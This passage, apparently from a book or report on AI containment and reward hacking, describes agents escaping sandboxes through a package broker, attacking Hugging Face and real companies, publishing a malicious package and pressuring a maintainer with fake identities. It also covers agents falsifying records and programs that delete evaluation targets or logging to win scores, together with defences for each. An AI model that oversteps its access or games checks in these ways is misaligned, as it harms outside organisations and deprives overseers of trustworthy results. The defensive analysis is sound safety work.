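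The last option is a simulated internet, a private network with its own websites, companies and computers. Agents can practise attacks there without harming anyone, which is why evaluators use such networks to test hacking ability. Somebody has to build everything the agent might visit, and the private network must have no link to the public one. If there is a link, the simulation makes an attack on a real company more likely, because the agent has reason to think that any company it finds is fictional.

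Different runs need different choices. OpenAI gave some of its research sandboxes no internet access and others limited browsing or package downloads.

### Traffic that no task required

ROME is an open-source agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training it by reinforcement learning on a platform that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. A small broker carries messages to and from the sandboxes and enforces rules about which outside addresses each one may contact.

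Researchers training an AI agent received firewall alerts about suspicious traffic, which they first took for an ordinary break-in, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). They then used logs to trace the traffic to the agent. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can give outsiders remote access, and had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

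Tom's Hardware, citing the paper, reports that the tasks had not asked for either action and that the agent did not need them to complete its work. ROME therefore doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which an agent breaks a rule because that is the easiest way to get a high score. The firewall alerts and logs are good evidence of what the agent did, but not of why it did it. The team's training method includes data meant to teach safe behaviour, which may make such actions rarer but does not block network connections.

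### A broker with unknown flaws

OpenAI's case was much larger, and its agents had a use for internet access. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. It installed software through a broker called Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

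Agents had been misusing the package store since May, when some agents in training began leaving notes there for others. OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date (2026) | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents continued to use the store |
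| 27 June | A security tool reported agents probing the research network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the store, and investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, withdrew the password that agents shared, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |

A limit on each agent's traffic, like the one Ray planned for Tierra, might have prevented the crash, but the crash also exposed the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

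On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents again reached the internet through the package store, using a different, previously unknown flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board in the store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

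Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not tell whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, where agents were by then breaking into research computers. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

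OpenAI stopped the test, removed the package store from its research sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release it. The company has since been tightening its monitoring and security checks.

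Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent went through the package store instead. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that have internet access themselves.

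The store also connected the sandboxes to one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same store, which does not keep its users' activity separate. This made each discovery far more dangerous, because an agent that found a flaw could share it with the others. One agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and within hours hundreds of others had abandoned their own work and joined in through the message board. Giving each sandbox its own package store would have removed this connection, but not the flaws in the software.

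Agents turned to the message board in large part because they had been given impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI gave more time were also more likely to end up on the board.

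### A network left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

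The tests took place in simulated networks built by Irregular, a company that makes such tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but some machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the connection until the review.

Each task was to find a piece of secret information on another computer. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in Python's main public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages,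 and Claude used passwords from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its tests of hacking ability the same day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It then notified the organisations. The two it could reach at first had not detected anything, so they might never have found out without the review.

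The first review was also incomplete. While collecting records for METR, which is to investigate independently, Anthropic found some runs with internet access that its search had missed. One was a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then ran an automatic filter over about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it picked out. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

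Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review covered every run in which a connection seemed possible, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has a connection.

### A network left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, which they could use to download tools, and disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

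In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

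Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs altogether, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in 35. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and it left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these counts don't mean that Mythos 5 would do the same in one test out of five.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access and is building finer network controls and live monitoring for these tests.

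AISI does not describe the incident as a sandbox escape because no agent broke out of its virtual machine. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but not anyone else's. Downloading a tool requires only read access to the internet, but AISI's connection also let agents create accounts and send messages. A broker that supplied approved tools would have met the need at much lower risk, provided that the broker itself was secure.

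### How far misconfiguration explains the cases

Incorrect settings may not explain all these incidents, although Anthropic said in July that its own were closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise says that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

| Case | Access the designers intended | How agents got further | Who noticed first |
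|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Limited by rules for each sandbox | The agent opened an outside connection that no task called for | The team, through firewall alerts |
| OpenAI | Software packages through a broker | Agents found unknown flaws in the broker | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | None | A misunderstanding with a partner left the network open | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI | Open internet, for downloading tools | Nothing stopped agents from doing other things | AISI, through security monitoring |

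Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents, in which agents got out of their sandboxes, would have happened on an isolated network. Somebody could have found the fault before the test by trying to open an outside web page from the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes misconfigured sandboxes from escapes in which a model exploits a flaw. The company found no escapes of that sort in recent tests run with its own sandbox software.

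OpenAI also made configuration mistakes. Its agents shared one password and one package store, and it restarted the tests two days after finding that somebody had taken control of the store. It had revoked the password and blocked the known flaws by then, but agents found a new flaw within about a day. Checking the settings would not have revealed this flaw, because even the software's developer did not know about it.

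It is more useful to limit the word "misconfiguration" to settings that differ from the intended design, because wrong settings and unknown flaws need different remedies. An engineer can correct a wrong setting by comparing the system with its design. Unknown flaws call for a simpler broker, or for a second barrier that still holds when the broker fails. Giving such capable agents access to a complicated package store could also be called a misconfiguration, since they could not have used the store to get out if they had no network connection. But that would stretch the word to cover any design that an agent defeats.

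In several of the cases, organisations also relied on instructions as if they were barriers. Anthropic wrongly told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, which could not have stopped it from using the connection. AISI relied partly on the models' training and assumed they did not need to be told to leave strangers alone. Clearer instructions would probably have helped. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But ExploitGym's instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get round that rule.

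An open connection also doesn't explain why an agent used it to attack somebody. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. Anthropic has since changed its view and now blames the models' behaviour as well as the network. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

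### What the agents appeared to believe and want

The evidence about agents' motives comes mainly from transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. In OpenAI's case, the transcripts show that agents often recognised that the attack was unauthorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Another acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. For example, one asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person.

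OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but did not submit them because they believed a checker would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such checker, so the agents would have received full marks if they had submitted the answers.

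These findings have limits. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They found that it made errors and judged the agents too charitably. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI's terms excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The main facts, such as the number of agents involved, don't depend much on interpretation, but the percentages for motives do, and Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check those classifications in detail.

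Anthropic's case shows how misleading an agent's explanation can be. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that it believed this. Anthropic later tested the claim by re-running the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the evidence that the internet was real was clearer, Mythos 5 more often admitted that it might do harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same results without the preceding events were also much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

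The same method made the research model look worse. In the original run, the model stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real. Anthropic had cited this in July as an encouraging sign, but the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so the original result may have been luck.

All these accounts, except the one about ROME, describe agents trying to finish their assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of any other goal, and AISI attributes its agents' deception to their persistence with a hard task. AISI still cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

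Re-running a transcript tests an agent's explanation better than reading the transcript does, but it cannot fully show what the agent would do in reality. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and before doing so they always stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the test does not show whether they would have held back on the real internet.

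## Keeping the score out of the candidates' reach

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test scored them. An evolved program can usually reach its evaluator much more easily, because the two tend to run in the same sandbox. The evaluator has to start each candidate, give it inputs and read its output, which is easiest when they run together. A virtual machine around both protects the experimenter's computer but leaves the score exposed to the candidates.

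### How GenProg scores a repair

GenProg, the program-repair system whose candidates slept past their time limit, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the fault. The others pass, and they represent behaviour that the repair must keep. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, describe the loop:

1. GenProg makes 40 variants of the program by randomly deleting statements, inserting copies of others or swapping two. It copies statements only from the same program, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it in another. It concentrates on statements that run during the failing test.
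2. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and adds up a score, in which each ordinary test passed counts 1 and each previously failing test passed counts 10. A variant that does not compile scores 0.
3. It selects 20 variants, favouring high scores, then exchanges parts between them and mutates them to fill the next generation.
4. It stops when a variant passes every test or after ten generations. It then removes every change that makes no difference to the tests, which leaves a repair of about five lines on average.

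One of the faults let an attacker crash a small web server with a malicious request. A simple test would send that request and check that the server was still running, but a server that ignores all requests would pass too. That useless server would score 10 for passing this test alone, while the original, which passes all six ordinary tests but fails this one, would score 6. In the experiment, the researchers followed the attack with an ordinary request for a page and required the correct page in reply, so a server that ignores requests scores 0.

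### The empty list and the missing files

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Tests for code written by people rarely include that check, since no programmer would submit such a repair.

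The program touched only its own output, so no sandbox would have prevented this. The remedy is to also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. If the input is 3, 1, 2, only the output 1, 2, 3 passes both checks.

In another experiment, text files held the correct outputs, and the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to these targets. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. When the researchers read the programs, they found that the code was still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the fitness function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing.

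An exploit normally spreads by inheritance, as the falling towers did, but this one spread through the disk. Every candidate that ran after the deletion scored perfectly whatever its code did, even if it was unrelated to the program that deleted the files. If the twentieth of 40 candidates deletes the files, the first 19 keep their real scores and the other 21 get perfect ones, so selection favours candidates for running later. From the next generation on, all 40 score perfectly and the choice of parents is random. The program that deleted the files also gets the same score as those that ran after it, so the scores do not show which program to remove.

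### Redesigning the file comparison

Suppose the target file has 100 lines, and the test starts at 100 points and subtracts one for each line the candidate gets wrong. If the file is missing, there are no lines to get wrong, so the score stays at 100. The obvious fix is to give 0 points when the file is missing. The table compares this fix with keeping the target outside the sandbox.

| Situation | Original test | Missing file scores 0 | Target kept outside |
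|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Program with 40 wrong lines | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct program, after another candidate deleted the target | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Program with 40 wrong lines, after the same deletion | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Program with 40 wrong lines that replaces the target with its own output | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The obvious repair stops the culprit from profiting, but one deletion now makes every later candidate fail, including correct ones. It also misses a candidate that changes the file instead of deleting it. The third design avoids both problems:

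1. The evaluator keeps the target outside the sandbox and gives the candidate only the input.
2. Each candidate runs in a fresh sandbox. When it finishes or runs out of time, the evaluator stops everything it started and copies out its output as plain text.
3. If the output is missing or unreadable, the candidate scores 0.
4. Otherwise, the evaluator starts at 0 and adds a point for each line that matches. It expects 100 lines, a number that the researcher set before the run, so a shortened file cannot make the test easier.
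5. If the target itself is missing or has changed, the evaluator stops the whole run without giving a score. No candidate should have been able to touch the file, so something is wrong with the sandbox.

Counting upwards matters because a program then gets no points by default. In the original test, a program got a full score whenever the test found no errors, even if there was nothing to compare.

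### When a language model writes the candidates

GenProg found its exploits by shuffling statements, whereas a language model can write exploits that need several coordinated lines of code, including exploits that depend on how the evaluator's programming language works.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but one mathematician reported that a run had created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, asking for the length of such an object runs the object's own code, so an evaluator that relies on the answer is using a number the candidate can control. It would be safer for the evaluator to accept only plain data, such as numbers written as text, and then build and count the list itself.

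*Let the Barbarians In* describes a load-balancing failure that plain data would not have prevented. Some large language models consist of many parts called experts, and the task was to spread the experts over graphics processors so that each processor did a similar amount of work. The search achieved a very even spread by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, so the researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In another task, sending data between clouds cheaply, a candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Both tests had the same flaw as the sorting test, which measured a property of the output without checking that the output was complete.

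The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that improves itself by editing its own code, did something closer to deleting the target files. One experiment aimed to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent writes as though it had used a tool when it had not. The scoring code relied on special markers that the agent's software logged to indicate tool use. According to *Darwin Godel Machine*, one version of the agent removed the logging of these markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and scored highly without solving the problem. The developers had hidden the scoring code from the agent, but the log came from software that the agent was free to rewrite. Another version, whose ancestors had used that freedom to improve the logging, reduced the hallucinations somewhat without cheating.

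In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models evolve faster programs for graphics processors. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the programs were no faster. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the correctness check. Speed is especially risky to reward without a reliable check, because a program can run faster by skipping the work it is supposed to do.

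### Separating the evaluator from the candidate

The most basic defence is to run the evaluator as a separate process, with its own memory and permissions, and to deny candidates write access to its files. This would have protected the target files, and it keeps a candidate from tampering with the evaluator's memory. If the files contain the answers, candidates must be denied read access too, since they could otherwise print the targets.

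Separation also has to cover everything the score depends on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's case, the program that runs the tools could have kept the log where the agent couldn't reach it. The redefined list shows that a separate evaluator is still exposed if it runs code that arrives with the candidate's answer.

A fresh environment for each candidate keeps its side effects from reaching its peers, but the candidate can still benefit from them. With the original file comparison, a program that deleted its private copy of the targets would still get 100 points. Its peers would get correct scores, so selection would now favour the deleting program and spread the deletion by inheritance. A fresh environment without separation can therefore make this exploit more successful.

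Some arrangements that look like separate environments mainly prevent accidents. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gives each coding agent its own working folder so that several can edit the same project without overwriting each other's files. Running four agents at a time this way made the searches 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast. But the folders share the project's underlying records, and the starting project contains the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, so the agents can study how the scoring works.

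### Recomputing the result

An evaluator should compute the score itself from the finished result, and not trust any length, running time or score that a candidate reports. This is practical when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Vesper's test problem, for example, is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator needs only the positions and radii to check a solution.

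The best valid total in these experiments was about 2.636. In the runs with the stronger of two models and no check for cheating, some programs scored above ten billion. No circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the radii of 26 circles cannot total more than 13. The researchers excluded scores above 3 from their reported results. A ceiling like this is very easy to apply and catches absurd scores, but it would miss a false score of 2.64.

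In mathematics, the check may be only approximate. In the 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested only sample points. Suppose that a function must be positive from 0 to 1 and the evaluator tests every multiple of 0.001. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at all 1,001 of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even though it is negative on half the interval. Random sample points would quickly catch this function but could miss one with a single narrow dip below zero. AlphaEvolve also exploited setups that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

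Georgiev and colleagues checked some of their results in other ways. One problem was to find small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a number system with a prime number of elements. AlphaEvolve found constructions that seemed to work for many primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system, then derived formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, AlphaProof turned the argument into a computer-checkable proof. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proofs by hand.

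Even an exact calculation verifies only the property that somebody chose to calculate. The load balancer's work really was evenly spread.

### Hiding the tests

A test is harder to exploit when neither the candidate nor the model writing the candidate can see it. In experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cheated more often when the scoring functions were not hidden. But hiding the functions did not prevent an agent from removing the markers, which it could find in its own code.

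Hidden tests also help against programs that fit the visible tests too closely. To close a security hole in PHP, a programming language for websites, GenProg disabled the replacement of single characters in text. The repair passed because none of the three ordinary tests depended on that feature. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues write in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that a set of tests never fully describes what a program should do, so some wrong program can always pass. Researchers now also judge repairs with tests the search never used, newly generated tests and large numbers of random inputs.

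How much a missed feature matters depends on the users. When the GenProg team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share whose results changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) reports that, in the team's experience, weak tests are more likely to make a program lose some of its functions than to introduce a new security hole.

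Hidden tests become less reliable with use because every score reveals something about them. Suppose a hidden test has 20 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports how many answers are right. If a search starts with a program that prints a fixed list of answers, changes one answer at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score, it can reach a perfect score in at most 21 tries without anyone seeing the questions. A search that makes thousands of tries can exploit a much larger test in the same way, so researchers need a second hidden set whose scores never influence the choice of parents.

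Variety within the tests also matters. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* was to schedule computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that are not always available. Scheduling rules evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, and including varied patterns in the tests reduced the problem.

### Limiting what the model may edit

The candidate that left out data was supposed to change only the function that chose the data's routes. It could drop some of the data because the language model was allowed to rewrite the whole file, as it was in the case of the deleted memory limit. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking markedly more frequent and harder to spot than small edits.

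Small edits help only if software enforces the boundary, and OpenEvolve did not enforce it. Even with enforcement, small edits would probably not have stopped the load balancer, because the task itself was to decide how to treat each expert. They also make it harder to find a solution that differs greatly from its parent. The paper therefore recommends first removing from the file any code that does not need to evolve, then starting with small edits and allowing rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

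### Using a second model as an inspector

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a language model that checks a planned experiment for known patterns of reward hacking before the run. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective at catching common loopholes, but new ones still often emerged during runs. One user said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The mathematicians usually got good results by starting a short run, looking at what it produced, and restarting it with a better evaluation function.

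Vesper instead has a second agent read each program after it is scored and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents. This agent was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models the researchers used. It flagged 7.8% of the programs written by the stronger GPT-5.2-codex in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none of those written by GPT-5.1-codex-mini.

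The researchers conclude that more capable models cheat more. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker model wrote only about 100 programs per run, but at the stronger model's rates, about 8 of them in one setup and 14 in the other would have been hacks. A bigger concern is that the weaker model was inspecting its own work and may have missed its own hacks. However, the runs without an inspector also support the conclusion, since the impossible scores appeared only with the stronger model. The conclusion is plausible for these two models on this problem, although each setup had only two runs.

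It is less clear that the inspector improved the search. In one setup with the stronger model, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without it. In the other, the inspector run scored slightly lower, at 2.63110. Impossible scores can therefore enter a population without ruining the search, although the paper warns that a single cheat can make the rest of a run meaningless. Vesper divides its population into five groups that exchange programs only occasionally, which may have limited the damage.

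Inspection also uses tokens, the units of text that language models process. With the same token budget, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when the inspector was on. Inspecting only the programs that are about to become parents or set a record would use fewer tokens. The inspector would still have to recognise exploits in code written by a model stronger than itself, and that code may include comments explaining why the program is correct.

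## Simulators and physical hardware as leaky boxes

An evaluator can keep its files away from candidates, but a simulated robot has to move in the simulator that scores it. The robot can therefore exploit any error in the simulated physics, even if it cannot change any code. A circuit on a real chip can instead exploit electrical effects in the chip and the room that its designers never considered.

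Researchers usually train robots in simulation first because, as Lehman explains, tests on a real robot are slow, tedious and expensive, and can damage the robot or hurt people nearby. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs thousands of times without breaking anything. But a simulator has to make approximations, such as calculating the state of the world at separate moments and skipping what happens between them. These approximations usually work well for the movements the programmer had in mind, but an optimiser also tries other movements and keeps any that score well.

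### Three errors and their repairs

Karl Sims also bred creatures to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. This is nearly true for slow movements, but when a body part swings back and forth quickly, the force on it changes a lot within a step, and the error can add energy that no muscle supplied.

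A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple example. Its energy should stay the same, but each step of the Euler method multiplies it by

1 + (hω)²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Suppose that a step lasts 0.01 seconds. A weight that swings 1.6 times a second gains 1% in each step, so after one second it has 2.7 times its original energy. A weight that swings ten times as fast doubles its energy in every step.

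Some of Sims's creatures evolved to swim at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Sims fixed the fault, and his published system used a more accurate method that estimates the error in each step and adjusts the step's length. He also had to fix the collision code, because some creatures could throw themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their bodies together.

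Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built of small cells. Their simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, because it estimated these were less stable. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells, which lengthened the steps. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between contact checks. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

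A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink 1 mm into the ground during a 1 ms time step, or 1 cm during a 10 ms step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, sinking ten times as deep stores a hundred times the energy. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated. The last two changes also reduced the robots' influence over how accurately the simulator tested them.

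In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created forces too large for the simulator to store. A number with 16 binary digits, for example, can only go up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero.

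Lehman and colleagues do not describe how Feldt fixed the problem. A programmer could store the force in a number type with a larger range, which makes overflow harder to reach, and also fail any candidate whose calculation overflows. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software faults, an idea that helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

Fixing one error may only lead the search to another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well for arrangements a physicist would think to try.

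### What an exploit becomes on a real machine

Many simulator exploits would stop working on a real machine. A real robot that twitched like Sims's swimmers would gain no free energy and would probably wear out its motors without getting far. Feldt's brake would have been much more dangerous, because it would have applied enormous force and could have torn the aircraft apart. The error was in the quantity meant to measure danger, so some of the most violent stops got the best scores.

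A robot can also be dangerous without exploiting anything. Lehman warns that a simulator may never present a situation that matters for safety. A robot trained only on dry floors, for instance, may slip on a wet one.

### Catching exploits before the transfer

Watching a candidate move often exposes an exploit that its score hides. Peter Krcah's long-poled creatures seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold until Krcah saw them somersault. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, evolution began taking five times as long. They watched the arm and found it whipping its elbow round to turn its whole body, because a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. With Feldt's brake, the warning sign was that evolution solved a hard problem quickly.

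Researchers can rerun candidates with shorter time steps. In the spring example, steps a tenth as long would add about 10% to the energy in one second instead of 170%. A creature that really paddles should swim at about the same speed with either step length. The shorter steps take ten times as much computation, so it makes sense to use them only for the best candidates. The evaluator can also add up the energy that a creature's muscles supply and reject any creature that ends up with more energy than that.

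A second simulator can catch errors that only the first one makes. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami rebuilt Sims's system with ready-made physics engines that researchers can swap on the fly, which makes this test convenient. However, two engines may share a weakness, such as crude modelling of contact with the ground. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* reviews other attempts to repeat Sims's work and highlights deficiencies in ready-made engines.

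Adding noise, such as small random changes to starting position or friction, helps prevent exploits that depend on an exact pattern. In one experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated. The best networks ate every second object without learning to tell them apart. Shuffling the order solved the problem.

The last check is a test on the real machine, which researchers can run in stages, starting at low power and away from people. Antoine Cully and colleagues used a simulation to evolve many gaits for a six-legged robot. When they damaged the real robot, it tried a few of these gaits, used the results to choose the next ones, and in under two minutes found one that worked.

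The table gives a rough judgement of how these checks would have worked on the three exploits.

| Check | Twitching swimmers | Vibrating soft robots | Overflowing brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Shorter time steps | Yes | Yes, if the researcher sets the step by hand | No |
| Second simulator | Yes, if it is more accurate | Yes, if it handles contact differently | Yes, if it stores larger numbers |
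| Noise | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Real machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps with a crash |

### Thompson's chip

Testing candidates on real hardware from the start avoids simulation errors, but it also lets candidates exploit any physical effect in the device, including those that engineers normally ignore. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known case. Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose memory settings determine which logical operation each cell performs and how the cells connect. The chip's internal connections carry signals in only one direction, so no setting could damage it, and Thompson could let evolution produce any arrangement.

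The evolved circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, but no clock or outside components. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

Each generation had 50 candidates. Thompson's equipment loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Circuits that passed their input straight through initially scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them, so Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero.

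The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks.

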